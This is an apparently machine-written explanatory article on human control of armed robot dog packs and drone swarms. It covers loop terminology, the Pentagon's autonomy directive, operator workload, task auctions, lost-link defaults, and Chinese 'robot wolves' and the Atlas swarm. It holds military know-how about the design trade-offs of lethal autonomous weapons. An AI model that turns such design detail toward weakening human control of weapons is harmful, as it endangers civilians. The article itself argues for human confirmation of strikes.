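# Human control of armed robot dog packs and drone swarms: in the loop, on the loop, and one operator for many machines

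## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Armed robot dogs and armed drones can cross ground, search it and take up firing positions without a person steering them. Armies are testing them in groups, with software controlling their movement and a human operator approving each strike. This is usually called keeping a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" watches and can step in, but does not have to approve anything. If the operator does nothing, the machines can still strike under the second arrangement but not under the first.

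A *pack* is a small group of four-legged ground robots that have different roles and share sensor data, so one robot's camera can find a target for another's gun. A *swarm* is a larger group, here mostly of drones, whose members coordinate with one another and which an operator commands as a group. A *nomination* is a report from the pack's or swarm's software to the operator that it has classed something as a target. *Confirmation* is a person's positive approval of a strike, without which nothing fires. A *veto* is the power to stop a strike that will otherwise go ahead.

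An operator in the loop or on the loop can spare a target if they are paying attention and have plenty of time, but operators' attention sometimes lapses and they rarely have that much time.

### Three positions for the person

The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it. The best-known account of where a person can stand in relation to that cycle comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that the campaign group wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) to argue for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. It sorts robotic weapons into three kinds:

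- Human-in-the-loop weapons pick a target and attack it "only with a human command".
- Human-on-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator "who can override the robots' actions".
- Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both "without any human input or interaction".

Some on-the-loop weapons have been in service for years. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) gives as examples the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which detect an incoming missile or rocket and respond automatically. There is little reason to insist on human confirmation for these systems, because the rocket arrives in seconds and the target is another weapon. Neither reason applies to an armed robot dog in a street full of people. Human Rights Watch and IHRC left systems like Phalanx and Iron Dome out of their proposed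 ban, and preferred to call them "automatic" rather than autonomous because they run through a fixed sequence in a structured setting.

Human Rights Watch noted that a weapon can have a person on the loop on paper but be out of the loop in practice because the supervision is so limited. The group therefore used "fully autonomous weapon" both for these weapons and for those that are out of the loop by design. In support, it cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots. Thurnher wanted such robots to have some form of human override, and wrote that the oversight would not work if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement". Since an opponent and a proponent of these weapons agree that a nominal supervisor does not count, the point is probably sound. Here, "out of the loop" therefore means that no person can approve or stop the action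 *in time*, as when an operator has only a third of a second to press a stop button.

Thurnher's phrase also applies to confirmation. A person who approves every nomination without looking is formally in the loop. How often people drift towards that is a question for experiments, discussed in the section on how well people check a machine's choice of target.

### The Pentagon's categories

The US military uses its own terms, and its glossary does not include "in the loop" or "on the loop." Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines three relevant categories.

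A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators intervene and stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

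In 2013, Human Rights Watch and IHRC matched the terms in the first version of the Pentagon's directive to the loop terms: semi-autonomous corresponds to in the loop, supervised to on the loop, and autonomous to out of the loop. They noted that the match is inexact, because the Pentagon's autonomous category also includes supervised systems. So when an American official calls a weapon "autonomous", a person may or may not be able to stop it. The 2023 revision also dropped the word "human" before "operator", but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) observed, it defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

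A pack that waits for approval fits the department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Under that definition, software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and guide the munition in its last stretch of flight. The only task that must stay with the operator is selecting the individual target or specific group.

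The American category depends on who *selects* the target, which is not quite the same as who pulls the trigger. "Fire and forget" missiles home in on a target by themselves after launch. The department still counts them as semi-autonomous, its lowest category, if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, finds only the targets the operator selected. A missile can qualify even if nobody can call it back, because the operator selected the targets before launch.

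An operator may also select a specific group at once. The glossary's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class does not qualify, nor does a type such as one model of tank. For a pack, this presumably means that an operator can approve "those four men beside that van" with a single decision, but cannot approve "anyone with a rifle" and leave the software to choose the individuals. However, the glossary has no example involving people on foot, who scatter and mix with bystanders in a way that a flotilla does not.

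The definitions also use different verbs. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has picked. A robot dog might have software capable of doing the whole job and a setting that makes it hold fire until someone approves. Its capability suggests it is autonomous, but its intended use suggests it is semi-autonomous. Changing the setting would move the same hardware from the lowest category to the highest.

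The word "veto" also overstates the control operators must have in the supervised category. The definition requires that they be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but not that they be able to prevent the first shot. That standard is sensible for a gun shooting at a salvo of rockets, but when a gun is pointed at one person, the first shot is usually the whole engagement.

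These definitions may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a yearly review after that. The deadline was 3 September. After that month's UN talks in Geneva, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, citing the Washington Post, reported that the review was still going on (*SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*).

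There is even less agreement outside the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2026, an article in the online law journal Just Security argued that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons. It called for tighter definitions in the coming update rather than a new scheme.

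### A label for each function

The loop terms can be confusing because one machine does several jobs, and a person may have a different role in each. Suppose a pack positions itself but needs an operator's confirmation to fire. Human Rights Watch would have called it in the loop, because its categories concern selecting targets and delivering force, and this pack delivers no force without a command. But nobody steers the robots; the operator only watches them walk and can halt them. If the terms are extended to movement, the pack is on the loop for movement and in the loop for firing.

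| What the person does | Loop term, for fire | Category in the US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Steers the machine and fires its weapon from a distance | In the loop | Remotely operated platform |
| Leaves movement to the machine and approves each strike | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Leaves movement and strikes to the machine and can stop them | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |

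Either term can mislead, even when used honestly, if it is applied to the pack in the middle row, whose robots walk by themselves but need a soldier to approve targets. An officer thinking of how the robots walk might say the pack is on the loop, meaning that nobody has to steer it. A reader who knows only *Losing Humanity* will conclude that the robots shoot unless somebody stops them. Someone who hears instead that the pack has a human in the loop may picture a soldier steering the robots with a joystick.

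Applying the label to each function, rather than to the whole machine, leaves little room for either mistake. For example, it is more useful to say that a robot is "on the loop for movement and in the loop for fire" than that it is "on the loop." The Department of Defense already partly does this, since its semi-autonomous entry goes through the functions one at a time and reserves only one for the operator. Separate labels also show differences that a single label hides. A robot armed with a homing missile instead of a gun can be on the loop while it walks, in the loop while the operator selects the target, and out of the loop after the missile is launched.

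Packs and swarms make this more pressing because they can split the functions across several machines. One robot may carry the camera and another the gun, while the software that classifies the target runs on neither. CSIS makes a related argument about military AI generally, that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the force. Readers who doubt that legal category can still accept the underlying observation that inspecting the robot with the gun will not reveal how the pack selects targets.

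### A figure in a doorway

Suppose a pack is moving down a street. The scout's camera picks up a figure standing still in a doorway, holding something long. Software classifies the figure as an armed person and sends the position to an armed robot further back, which walks to a spot with a clear view of the door. A nomination appears on the operator's screen, with a picture, a box around the figure and a label. Up to this point, the process looks the same whether the army requires the operator to confirm an attack or only allows the operator to veto it.

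Under confirmation, the gun now does not fire unless the operator approves. She looks at the picture and approves if she decides that the long thing is a rifle and that she may lawfully attack. If she decides it is a broom, she rejects the nomination. The robot also does not fire if she gives no answer, perhaps because another nomination came in at the same moment, jamming has cut the radio, or she has stared at the picture for ten seconds and still can't tell what the object is.

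Under a veto, the operator gets the same nomination with a time limit. If she sees the broom and presses stop in time, the robot does not shoot the figure. If she is busy with the other nomination or still deciding when time runs out, the robot fires.

Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Pentagon spells out what happens by default when the operator does not respond, but it follows from their wording. A weapon that delivers force "only with a human command" does not fire without one, while a weapon that can engage "without further operator input after activation" can fire even if the operator says nothing. The label Human Rights Watch later adopted, autonomous weapons, implies the same default. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes these weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". The shot at the doorway therefore needs a human input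 under confirmation, but sensor output is enough under a veto.

If a pack needs a human in the loop to confirm each shot, it cannot fire when the radio link fails. This is bad for the soldiers relying on it but does not harm the person it might have shot. A human on the loop can only veto a shot, and the stop command travels over the same link. If the link fails, the operator can no longer stop the robots. Unless the designers have programmed them to hold fire whenever the signal drops, the human is then out of the loop, even though nobody decided to remove human control.

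Doubt matters at least as much. An operator looking at a poor picture of a stranger will often be unsure whether to allow a strike. When she is unsure, the stranger lives if the strike needs her confirmation but dies if she has only a veto, unless she makes a habit of stopping every strike she is unsure about. In that case, she is trying to run a confirmation system manually, under time pressure.

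Confirmation still carries a risk, because if the figure does have a rifle, he can fire it while the operator is looking. Human Rights Watch itself listed quicker response among the reasons militaries value autonomy, together with smaller crews and less risk to their own soldiers. The need for speed easily justifies autonomy against incoming rockets, but it is a much weaker argument at the doorway, where the nearest soldier may be several streets away and the machine facing the rifle is replaceable.

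Confirmation also leaves a gap. The directive lets software time the shot in a semi-autonomous weapon, so some time can pass between the operator's approval and the firing. In that time, the man with the rifle whom she approved as a target may step back inside and his neighbour may step out. The software is tracking a shape in the doorway, so it may fire at the neighbour. A serious attempt to address this would give the operator both confirmation before the strike and a veto until the moment of firing, which the definitions don't rule out.

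What the robots do when the operator does not respond matters more with every machine added. If twelve robots nominate targets at once and the operator reviews only three in time, the other nine stand idle under a system that requires confirmation, but under a system that fires unless vetoed, they fire at targets that no person has looked at. In their 2013 review, Human Rights Watch and IHRC asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen on-the-loop weapons could still exercise the "appropriate" level of human judgment that the directive calls for, and complained that the directive gave no way to tell.

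## How control is divided between one operator and many machines

One person cannot steer twelve robots at once, so software steers them. The operator gives an order to the group, software turns it into jobs for individual robots, and the operator becomes involved again when a robot finds a possible target. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, called this human command "at the mission level", and thought that large swarms would require even deeper changes in how armies command.

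### From the order to the strike

Take the pack from the doorway example, but start an hour earlier. Its mission has eight steps:

1. The operator sets the aim, the area and the limits. She might order the pack to search four streets, stay out of a schoolyard and come back within two hours. She sees a map, and every mark on it is her decision or her commander's.
2. Software divides the work. It gives each scout a street and keeps the armed robots behind them. The operator sees the plan if the designers chose to display it.
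3. The robots walk to their positions. Software picks the paths and keeps the robots from colliding. The operator sees symbols moving on the map and can halt them.
4. The scouts' sensors find objects, and software sorts these into classes. No person decides anything here, and the operator sees nothing of what the software discards.
5. Software sends a nomination. The designers decided earlier how strong a match must be before this happens. The operator sees a picture, a label and perhaps a confidence score.
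6. The operator confirms or refuses, on the strength of that picture and whatever else she knows about the street.
7. An armed robot carries out the strike. Software may choose which robot fires and when. The operator sees a camera picture, if the radio link holds.
8. Someone assesses the result. The operator looks at new pictures and judges whether the strike hit the target and whether it hit anyone else. If software makes this judgment and orders a second shot, her one confirmation has covered two strikes.

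The operator makes most of the decisions at the start and end of this chain, and software makes most of those in between. Before a nomination reaches her, software has already chosen where to point the scout's camera and which people along its route to bring to her attention. She can refuse the nomination, but she can't take into account a bystander just outside the frame.

It therefore helps if the operator can do more than say yes or no. In CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, unmanned vehicles sent proposals to a supervisor. According to *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, the supervisor could approve a proposal, disapprove it or tell the group to collect more data. An operator needs that last option when she can't tell a rifle from a broom. *Crisis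 Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms for disaster response, argues more broadly that human control depends on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, and whether they can contest and override the machine.

The operator also needs different information at different points along the chain. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people guided a swarm through a foraging task. They did about equally well whether the display showed every robot's position or only the swarm's centre and average heading. A person can apparently move a swarm without knowing where each robot is, but nobody should approve a strike knowing only the swarm's centre and heading.

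Kolling and colleagues also use notation from computer science to describe how an operator's effort changes with the number of robots, n. Drawing a search area on a map takes one action whether ten robots or a hundred then search it, so they write the effort as O(1). If the operator has to attend to each robot in turn, the effort grows in proportion to n, written O(n). One of their examples is authenticating weapons release. The effort can grow even faster than n when the robots depend on one another and the operator has to manage the dependencies by hand.

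When an armed pack must wait for its operator to confirm each target, directing its movement takes the same effort however many robots it has, but confirming targets takes more effort as the robots nominate more of them. If checking a nomination takes ten seconds, twelve nominations take two minutes and ninety-six take sixteen. Better software for walking and searching will not shorten that queue and will probably lengthen it, because robots that search faster find more things to nominate.

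This difference matters when a company advertises how many robots one person can control. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the Chinese electronics group CETC claims that one person can control a swarm of ninety-six drones. One person may well be able to send that many drones somewhere, but that doesn't mean the same person could check ninety-six strikes.

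### Giving orders to a group

The least demanding way to command a group is to choose from a menu of behaviours that designers have written in advance, such as spreading out, gathering or patrolling. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) expected these "playbooks", which the US Naval Postgraduate School was developing, to become the most common method on the battlefield. The method suits beginners. In one experiment described in the survey by Kolling and colleagues, untrained people did better at a foraging task when they chose a behaviour for the swarm than when they placed virtual beacons that triggered the same behaviours in nearby robots.

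Choosing well is hard, though. In another experiment, people told a simulated swarm either to disperse or to gather, aiming to cover as much ground as possible. Over 50 trials, their average rose from 60% correct to 80%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even after practice, they were wrong about what the swarm would do one time in five. Verbruggen adds that a playbook reflects its designers' intentions rather than the operator's, which is a problem when the street contains something the designers didn't anticipate.

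The operator can also steer one robot as a leader and have the others follow. In a small study in which swarms searched for radiation sources, those with a human-driven leader did significantly better than a fully autonomous swarm. Followers can be designed to recognise the leader and copy its heading, or to adjust to all nearby robots without distinguishing the leader. Kolling and colleagues report that recognising the leader gave operators better control overall, while adjusting to all nearby robots worked better when sensor errors were large. In both designs the operator's influence is indirect, because robots at the back react to other followers.

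Marking areas on a map is closer to how armies already work. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones, planners wanted a flight plan for each drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the planners had to get used to needing "a box" instead, because the drones worked out their own paths in flight.

Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested area-marking with 31 people, who each guided 20 simulated robots towards a hidden target. The participants tapped squares on a tablet to mark hazards that the robots couldn't sense, and swiped to push nearby robots in a chosen direction. They improved with repeated attempts. The experimenters sometimes paused the task, blanked the screen and asked participants what was going on. Those who answered more accurately tended to do better at the task. The study supports area-marking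 as a way to guide a swarm, but it has little bearing on strikes because the robots were unarmed and the worst outcome was a broken robot.

An operator who marks an area needs to know whether the robots will treat it as a suggestion or a boundary. Kolling and colleagues describe a simulated drone swarm in which the operator could mark regions as likely or unlikely to contain targets, and a setting called "conformity" determined whether each drone followed the suggestion. That is fine for suggesting where to search, but every robot must obey a boundary around a schoolyard, whatever its settings.

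The most demanding method is to take over a single robot, for example to walk a scout sideways to see what the figure in the doorway is holding. Verbruggen notes that remote driving works only with little or no delay and constant updates, and that other robots in the swarm may respond to the one being driven. The operator also stops watching the other eleven robots. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, conclude from earlier experiments that people do better as supervisors than as drivers. In simulated foraging, even simple autonomous swarms beat people who controlled the robots' low-level actions, although people adapted better to unstructured environments. A street full of civilians is highly unstructured, which is a good reason to keep the option of taking over.

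An operator will switch between these methods during a mission, and designers have to decide who can change how much the robots do by themselves. Hussein and Abbass describe systems in which only the person can change the level of autonomy, systems in which software changes it based on its own estimate of the situation, and mixed systems in which software makes changes only in special circumstances, such as a tight time limit. A mixed system seems sensible for walking. If an army used one for firing, the software could switch the pack from waiting for the operator's confirmation to firing unless the operator vetoes it, just when the operator was too busy to veto.

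### Central, layered and decentralised command

An operator's order can reach the robots in several ways. Under central command, it goes to one robot, which gives each of the others its task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control. Under layered command, the operator sends orders to several "squad leaders", which pass them on. Under decentralised command, the whole group receives the order and the robots work out among themselves how to carry it out.

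| Command | Workload for the operator | Stopping the group |
|---|---|---|
| Central | More frequent and more detailed orders, but behaviour that is easier to predict | One message to one robot, which fails if that robot is lost and no other takes its place |
| Layered | Orders to a few leaders, whose reports come back with a delay | The message has to pass through every leader, and takes longer in larger groups |
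| Decentralised | Few orders, but it is hard to tell what the group is doing | No single robot can block the message, but every robot has to receive it |

No control structure is best at everything. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked several designs on resilience, predictability, speed, sophistication and how far the operator can intervene. They rated simpler structures as usually more predictable and decentralised ones as better at surviving losses. These rankings are their own judgments about designs that were still in development or testing in 2020. The researchers suggest that resilience and speed might matter most for a swarm attacking air defences, and that predictability might matter more than speed against soft targets. On that reasoning, an armed pack in a town should have a simple structure. This would probably be workable, since layered command reportedly works particularly well in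 small groups.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate decentralised designs as faster because the order goes straight to every robot, while Verbruggen warns that swarms can take quite some time to carry out an order because the robots must first coordinate. Both are probably right, since an order can reach the robots quickly even if they then coordinate slowly. Frequent orders make coordination harder. In a target-searching task that Kolling and colleagues describe, operators who gave orders frequently did worse than those who left the swarm alone for a while between orders.

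An order to stop firing should take effect immediately. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it might be difficult to abort a mission when a swarm acts dangerously, at least where the group's behaviour emerges from each robot reacting to its neighbours. She adds that engineers can verify that each robot meets its specification, but cannot verify the whole swarm's behaviour from its members' programming. These points suggest building the rule "do not fire without permission" into each robot, where engineers can test it. Each robot would then obey a stop order as soon as it received one, whatever the others were doing.

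### How an auction hands out the jobs

Robots without a central planner need a way to decide which of them does which job. Engineers call this task allocation, and one common method is an auction. Each robot calculates a number as its bid and sends it to the others. If the number is a travel time, the lowest bid wins.

Suppose an operator orders three unarmed scouts to watch a bridge, a crossroads and a hill. Their travel times, in minutes, are:

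| | Bridge | Crossroads | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout A | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Scout B | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Scout C | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The scouts bid their travel times for the bridge, then the crossroads, then the hill, and a scout that wins a job stops bidding. A wins the bridge with a bid of 2 minutes, B wins the crossroads with 4, and C gets the hill with 5. The total travel time is 11 minutes, and no other assignment gives a lower total.

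Now a parked lorry blocks A's route, and A's time to the bridge rises from 2 minutes to 6. The scouts run the auction again. B wins the bridge with 3 minutes, A wins the crossroads with 5, and C keeps the hill. The total is 13 minutes, compared with 15 if each scout had kept its old job. A and B have swapped jobs, although the operator's order has not changed and she may not know about the lorry.

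A poor radio can have the same effect. With the original times, if A's bids for the bridge and the crossroads never reach the others, B wins the bridge with a bid of 3 minutes, C wins the crossroads with 6, and A is left with the hill, 9 minutes away. The total is 18 minutes, the worst of the three cases, even though all three robots followed the rules correctly.

Swapping robots between observation posts is harmless, and an operator who had to approve every swap would lose the benefit of having software do it. In an attack, however, a swap can matter. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of an operator who chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole. The swarm then decides which unit attacks, based on parameters such as proximity and payload. Suppose the operator approved a strike on a man in a doorway because there was only a brick wall behind him from where one robot stood.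 If a robot across the street takes over the job, there may be a window behind him instead.

Some armies want more flexibility than this. DroneXL (2026), a trade site relaying coverage of a Chinese state television broadcast, reports a swarm of more than 200 drones that can each switch between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles by negotiating with the others. The operator of such a swarm could not tell at launch which drones would attack. She would regain some of that knowledge if each confirmation named the drone as well as the target, but she would then have to approve the strike again if the named drone broke down.

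### What one confirmation covers

The narrowest confirmation covers one target at one moment. For example, when an operator looks at a person in a doorway and gives her approval, it applies only to that person at that time.

A confirmation can also cover a group, such as four men beside a van. The operator has looked at all four, but if one then walks off and a fifth comes out of a shop, software has to work out which people her approval applies to.

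A still wider approval covers a class of targets within an area and a period, such as "anyone with a rifle in these four streets until six o'clock". The operator gives it without having looked at any of the people it covers. Suppose the software mistakes one bystander in 500 for an armed man, and 1,000 bystanders pass its cameras before six, so that it makes two such mistakes on average. An operator who confirms each strike sees pictures of both nominated targets and can refuse them. If she approved the whole class at noon instead, the robots shoot both bystanders without anyone checking.

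The numbers are invented, but the difference does not depend on them. An operator who approves a class of targets sets a rule for what kind of person the robots may attack, and software then applies that rule to each person they encounter. Although she approved the class only once, an official could still say that a human authorised every strike. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the pack would count as autonomous.

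An approval also becomes broader the longer it lasts. Permission to "shoot that man" is narrow if it expires after ten seconds. If it lasts an hour, the robots may lose sight of him, find somebody else in a similar jacket, and fire.

Approving a policy is sometimes reasonable, and some policies give the commander more control than others. Verbruggen compares two American missile systems. Commanders of the Aegis naval system write rules for each mission that limit how the crew can use it. These rules arguably express the commander's intent, and somebody must also insert a physical key before a missile can fire. Operators of the Patriot system choose from modes that its designers programmed, which express the intent of people who were never at the scene.

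Some researchers would give such advance rules a much larger role. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which people would draw up before deployment so that somebody bears moral and legal responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. A later work, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), argues that the debate should be about human command instead of human control. It describes it as paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit their capacity in order to meet demands for control.

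Labelling movement and fire separately resolves the paradox, because an army can want robots that find their own way down a street without wanting them to choose whom to shoot there. Advance directives may well make it clearer who is to blame afterwards, but they don't make anyone look at the target before a robot fires. They work best as an extra restriction, so that the robots may attack only within a certain area and period, and only after a person confirms each strike. They become a problem when they replace that confirmation.

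### Delay and lost links

Even a narrow confirmation goes out of date. Suppose the picture is two seconds old when it reaches the operator, she studies it for eight seconds, her answer takes one second to travel back, and the robot needs another four to get a clear view. In those 15 seconds, the man in the doorway could walk 21 metres at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second. He could also put down his rifle or raise his hands, or a child could come to the door.

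Swarms make the delay worse. Verbruggen reports that their signals tend to be slower and less well synchronised than those of other systems, especially in layered groups, where reports pass through leaders. In a foraging experiment described by Kolling and colleagues, delay hurt performance, but a display that predicted the swarm's motion reduced the effect. Such a display may help with movement, but it should not be used for strikes, because the operator would be approving a forecast of where a person will be, and a forecast that looks like a live picture is more misleading than a picture that is obviously old.

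A better approach is to let a confirmation expire. It could do so after a few seconds, or as soon as the target moves away, someone else steps into view or another robot takes over. The nomination would then go back to the operator. Software would still have to detect these changes, and software that mistakes a broom for a rifle can also miss a raised hand, so the operator still needs a live picture and a veto.

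If the radio link fails, she has neither. The robots then do whatever their designers or commanders chose in advance, and the main possibilities are these:

| Default | What the robots do | Does a person still confirm each strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stay where they are without firing | Yes |
| Return | Go back to an agreed place without firing | Yes |
| Continue the search | Keep moving and looking, and save nominations for later | Yes, if they cannot fire until the link returns |
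| Continue the attack | Go on striking | Only for targets that a person approved before the link failed |

Holding is simple, but it lets an opponent with a jammer stop the whole pack in the open. Returning may save the robots but abandons the mission. Continuing the search still does most of what the army wanted from the pack and leaves the decision to strike with a person. But the saved nominations may be several minutes old when the link comes back, so the operator should use them only to decide where to look, and confirm a strike only on a fresh picture.

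Continuing an attack after the link fails can mean finishing a strike that a person approved or starting a new one. If a person approved a strike on one man and the link fails a second before the shot, finishing the strike is much like letting a homing missile fly on after launch. The operator can no longer veto it, but the robot is still carrying out a human decision about a particular target. If the robot starts a new attack on someone no person has seen, the human is out of the loop. Approving a class of targets falls between these cases. If the operator approved a class at noon and the link then failed, the robots could keep attacking everyone who matched it until the approval ended at six. Nobody could stop them during that time, so a broader approval would allow them to kill more people.

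American policy has leaned towards having a robot stop when it has no link to its operator. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that, under the Pentagon's directive at the time, a weapon that couldn't complete an engagement as its operator intended should seek further input from the operator or end the engagement. A robot with no link can't seek input, so it would have to end the engagement.

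Chinese developers instead advertise drones that keep working when communications fail. A researcher at China's National University of Defence Technology said that the drones in the 200-strong swarm could plan their own paths under jamming, according to DroneXL. Drones that do this could still hold fire while they continue a search. The CETC engineers went further, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes them as saying that "even with zero signal" their drones can complete the mission together, and that they can operate "entirely on their own without human controls". The quotations don't make clear whether the mission includes strikes on targets that nobody has approved, which would leave no human confirmation, or only finishing a search, which would be much less alarming.

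There is little research on how operators cope with an intermittent link. *A review of human swarm interaction* lists degraded communications among the areas that need more work. Yet where jamming is routine, as in Ukraine, the machines could spend much of a mission following whatever behavior was preset for a lost link.

The safer defaults would be more dependable if permission to fire lapsed unless the operator's station kept renewing it, so that a broken link would withdraw the permission. Each robot would have to check for the operator's own signal, because robots in a decentralised pack may still be exchanging messages long after they have all lost contact with the operator. A robot that counted its neighbours' messages as a working link would never fall back to holding fire.

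## What China has shown of its robot wolves and the Atlas swarm

Chinese state media have publicised a pack of armed robot dogs, which they call "robot wolves", and two large drone swarms. They say one person commands each pack or swarm, and that the wolves wait for a person's permission to fire. The state broadcaster, CCTV, does not mention such permission in its account of Atlas, the drone swarm it has shown in most detail. Nearly all of this information comes from CCTV or the developers, and outsiders have had little chance to check it.

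### From an arms show to mock streets

Zeng Kan, who manages the wolf project, spoke to the state newspaper China Daily in an interview that Asia News Network published abroad as *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026). He works at the Automation Research Institute of China North Industries Group, the country's biggest maker of land weapons. The company began research on four-legged combat robots in 2020 and showed its first wolves at a domestic arms show in late 2022.

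Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* gives a different account, dating the first appearance to the 2024 Zhuhai airshow and crediting another state company, China South Industries Group. The two accounts may describe different machines, or one may be wrong. At that airshow, the wolves were on display as a team. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *China's AI-Powered 'Machine Wolf' Unveiled as Autonomous Combat Squad* (2024) classed the wolves as a hazard because they could cause harm but had not yet done so.

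CCTV showed soldiers in a July 2025 exercise advancing alongside wolves that carried weapons or surveillance equipment. A soldier named Hu Te said it was his first time commanding one. Other soldiers, hidden in camouflage suits, flew the small drones that scouted ahead and made mock suicide attacks, so the wolves and drones had separate operators at that stage.

The army paraded its newest four-legged robots through Beijing that September. Shiv Nadar University's *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* reports that several armed wolves took part in an assault exercise on 25 October. In simulated beach landings, wolves go ahead of the infantry and take the first fire, according to *China's War Wolves*, a 2026 memo by Singleton, Burnham and colleagues for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. The memo also describes wolves with rifles patrolling mock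 towns beside soldiers while drones watch from above.

The first footage of robot wolves in simulated street fighting came out in March 2026. CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026), from the state's international channel, presented them as a new generation with sturdier bodies and smarter controls. TVB News' *China unveils latest generation of robot wolves in urban combat* (2026), from a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported more than 100 of them. The much longer China Daily article does not include that figure, and TVB does not say how many people controlled them.

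### Three roles and a shared picture

Zeng offers buyers three models. Anying scouts, Yuxue carries weapons and Jidi carries supplies. Yuxue, the strike model, can carry an automatic rifle, micro missiles or a grenade launcher. Western readers may know the three as the Shadow, the Bloody and the Polar, which are evidently translations of the Chinese names.

Each robot can carry 25 kilograms, climb 30-centimetre steps and operate for at least two hours on a battery. The top speed is 15 kilometres an hour, but the wolves probably don't sustain it for long. Singleton and colleagues cite Chinese reports of a range of about 10 kilometres in nearly two hours, which is roughly walking pace. They also cite a formation in which two wolves advance and a third stays in reserve.

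The wolves share what their sensors pick up. AFP's *Dogs of war* (2025), citing CCTV, describes an earlier version in which a "pack leader" at the front gathered information about targets and sent back pictures, while other robots did the shooting or carried ammunition. By March 2026, CCTV was describing a collective sensing network. According to eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* (2026), the network lets the wolves make decisions together instead of each waiting for its own command. Neither account specifies whether these decisions are only about movement, such as which wolf takes the left side of a street, or also about whom to shoot.

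Soldiers can reportedly command the pack by voice, from an ordinary console, with a special glove or with a control mounted on their rifle. These methods make sense for movement, because a soldier in a street fight is using his hands for other things and can say "go to that corner" with a gesture or a few words. They make less sense for approving a strike, because the soldier first needs to see the target, and eWeek doesn't describe any display. He might have a small screen, or he might have to go back to the console for every shot. If he approves by voice, the software also has to tell "fire" from "wait" over the noise of gunfire.

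### What the wolves need before they fire

According to China Daily, the robots lock on to a target, then "send information to human controllers and wait for firing permission". The newspaper does not quote Zeng as saying this, although he is the most likely source. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported the same requirement in March, based on CCTV's documentary series *Unmanned Competition*. According to eWeek's summary of that report, the robots could identify and target by themselves, but the system "still required human confirmation before a strike".

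If this is accurate, a person is in the loop for decisions to fire. The two reports agree, but both rely on state media.

But the reports leave out most of the details that determine how much control this permission gives a soldier. They don't include what the wolves do if the link fails after they have locked on, or how long a permission lasts. It is also unclear whether permission for one wolf to shoot lets another fire instead from across the street, or whether a soldier can approve several targets at once.

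The reports also leave open whether the requirement is built into the robots or is only how Chinese soldiers currently use them. The wolves are for sale abroad, and if the requirement is a setting, a foreign army could presumably switch it off. 中华网's *机器狼“狼窝”来了 陆军无人化作战新星* (2026), a Chinese news site's preview of the Zhuhai airshow scheduled for 7 December 2026, claims that robots carrying rifles and ammunition boxes drew more attention from foreign delegations at an airshow than stealth jets did.

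### Atlas and the three vehicles

Atlas is a drone swarm made by CETC, the state electronics group whose one-operator claim was discussed in the previous section. It uses launch, command and support vehicles. The launch vehicle, called Swarm-2, carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds. A command vehicle can control up to 96 drones, according to Report.az's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), so it can handle the drones from two full launchers. The drones can carry cameras, explosives or radio relays, and the crew can choose the launch order, for example sending reconnaissance drones first.

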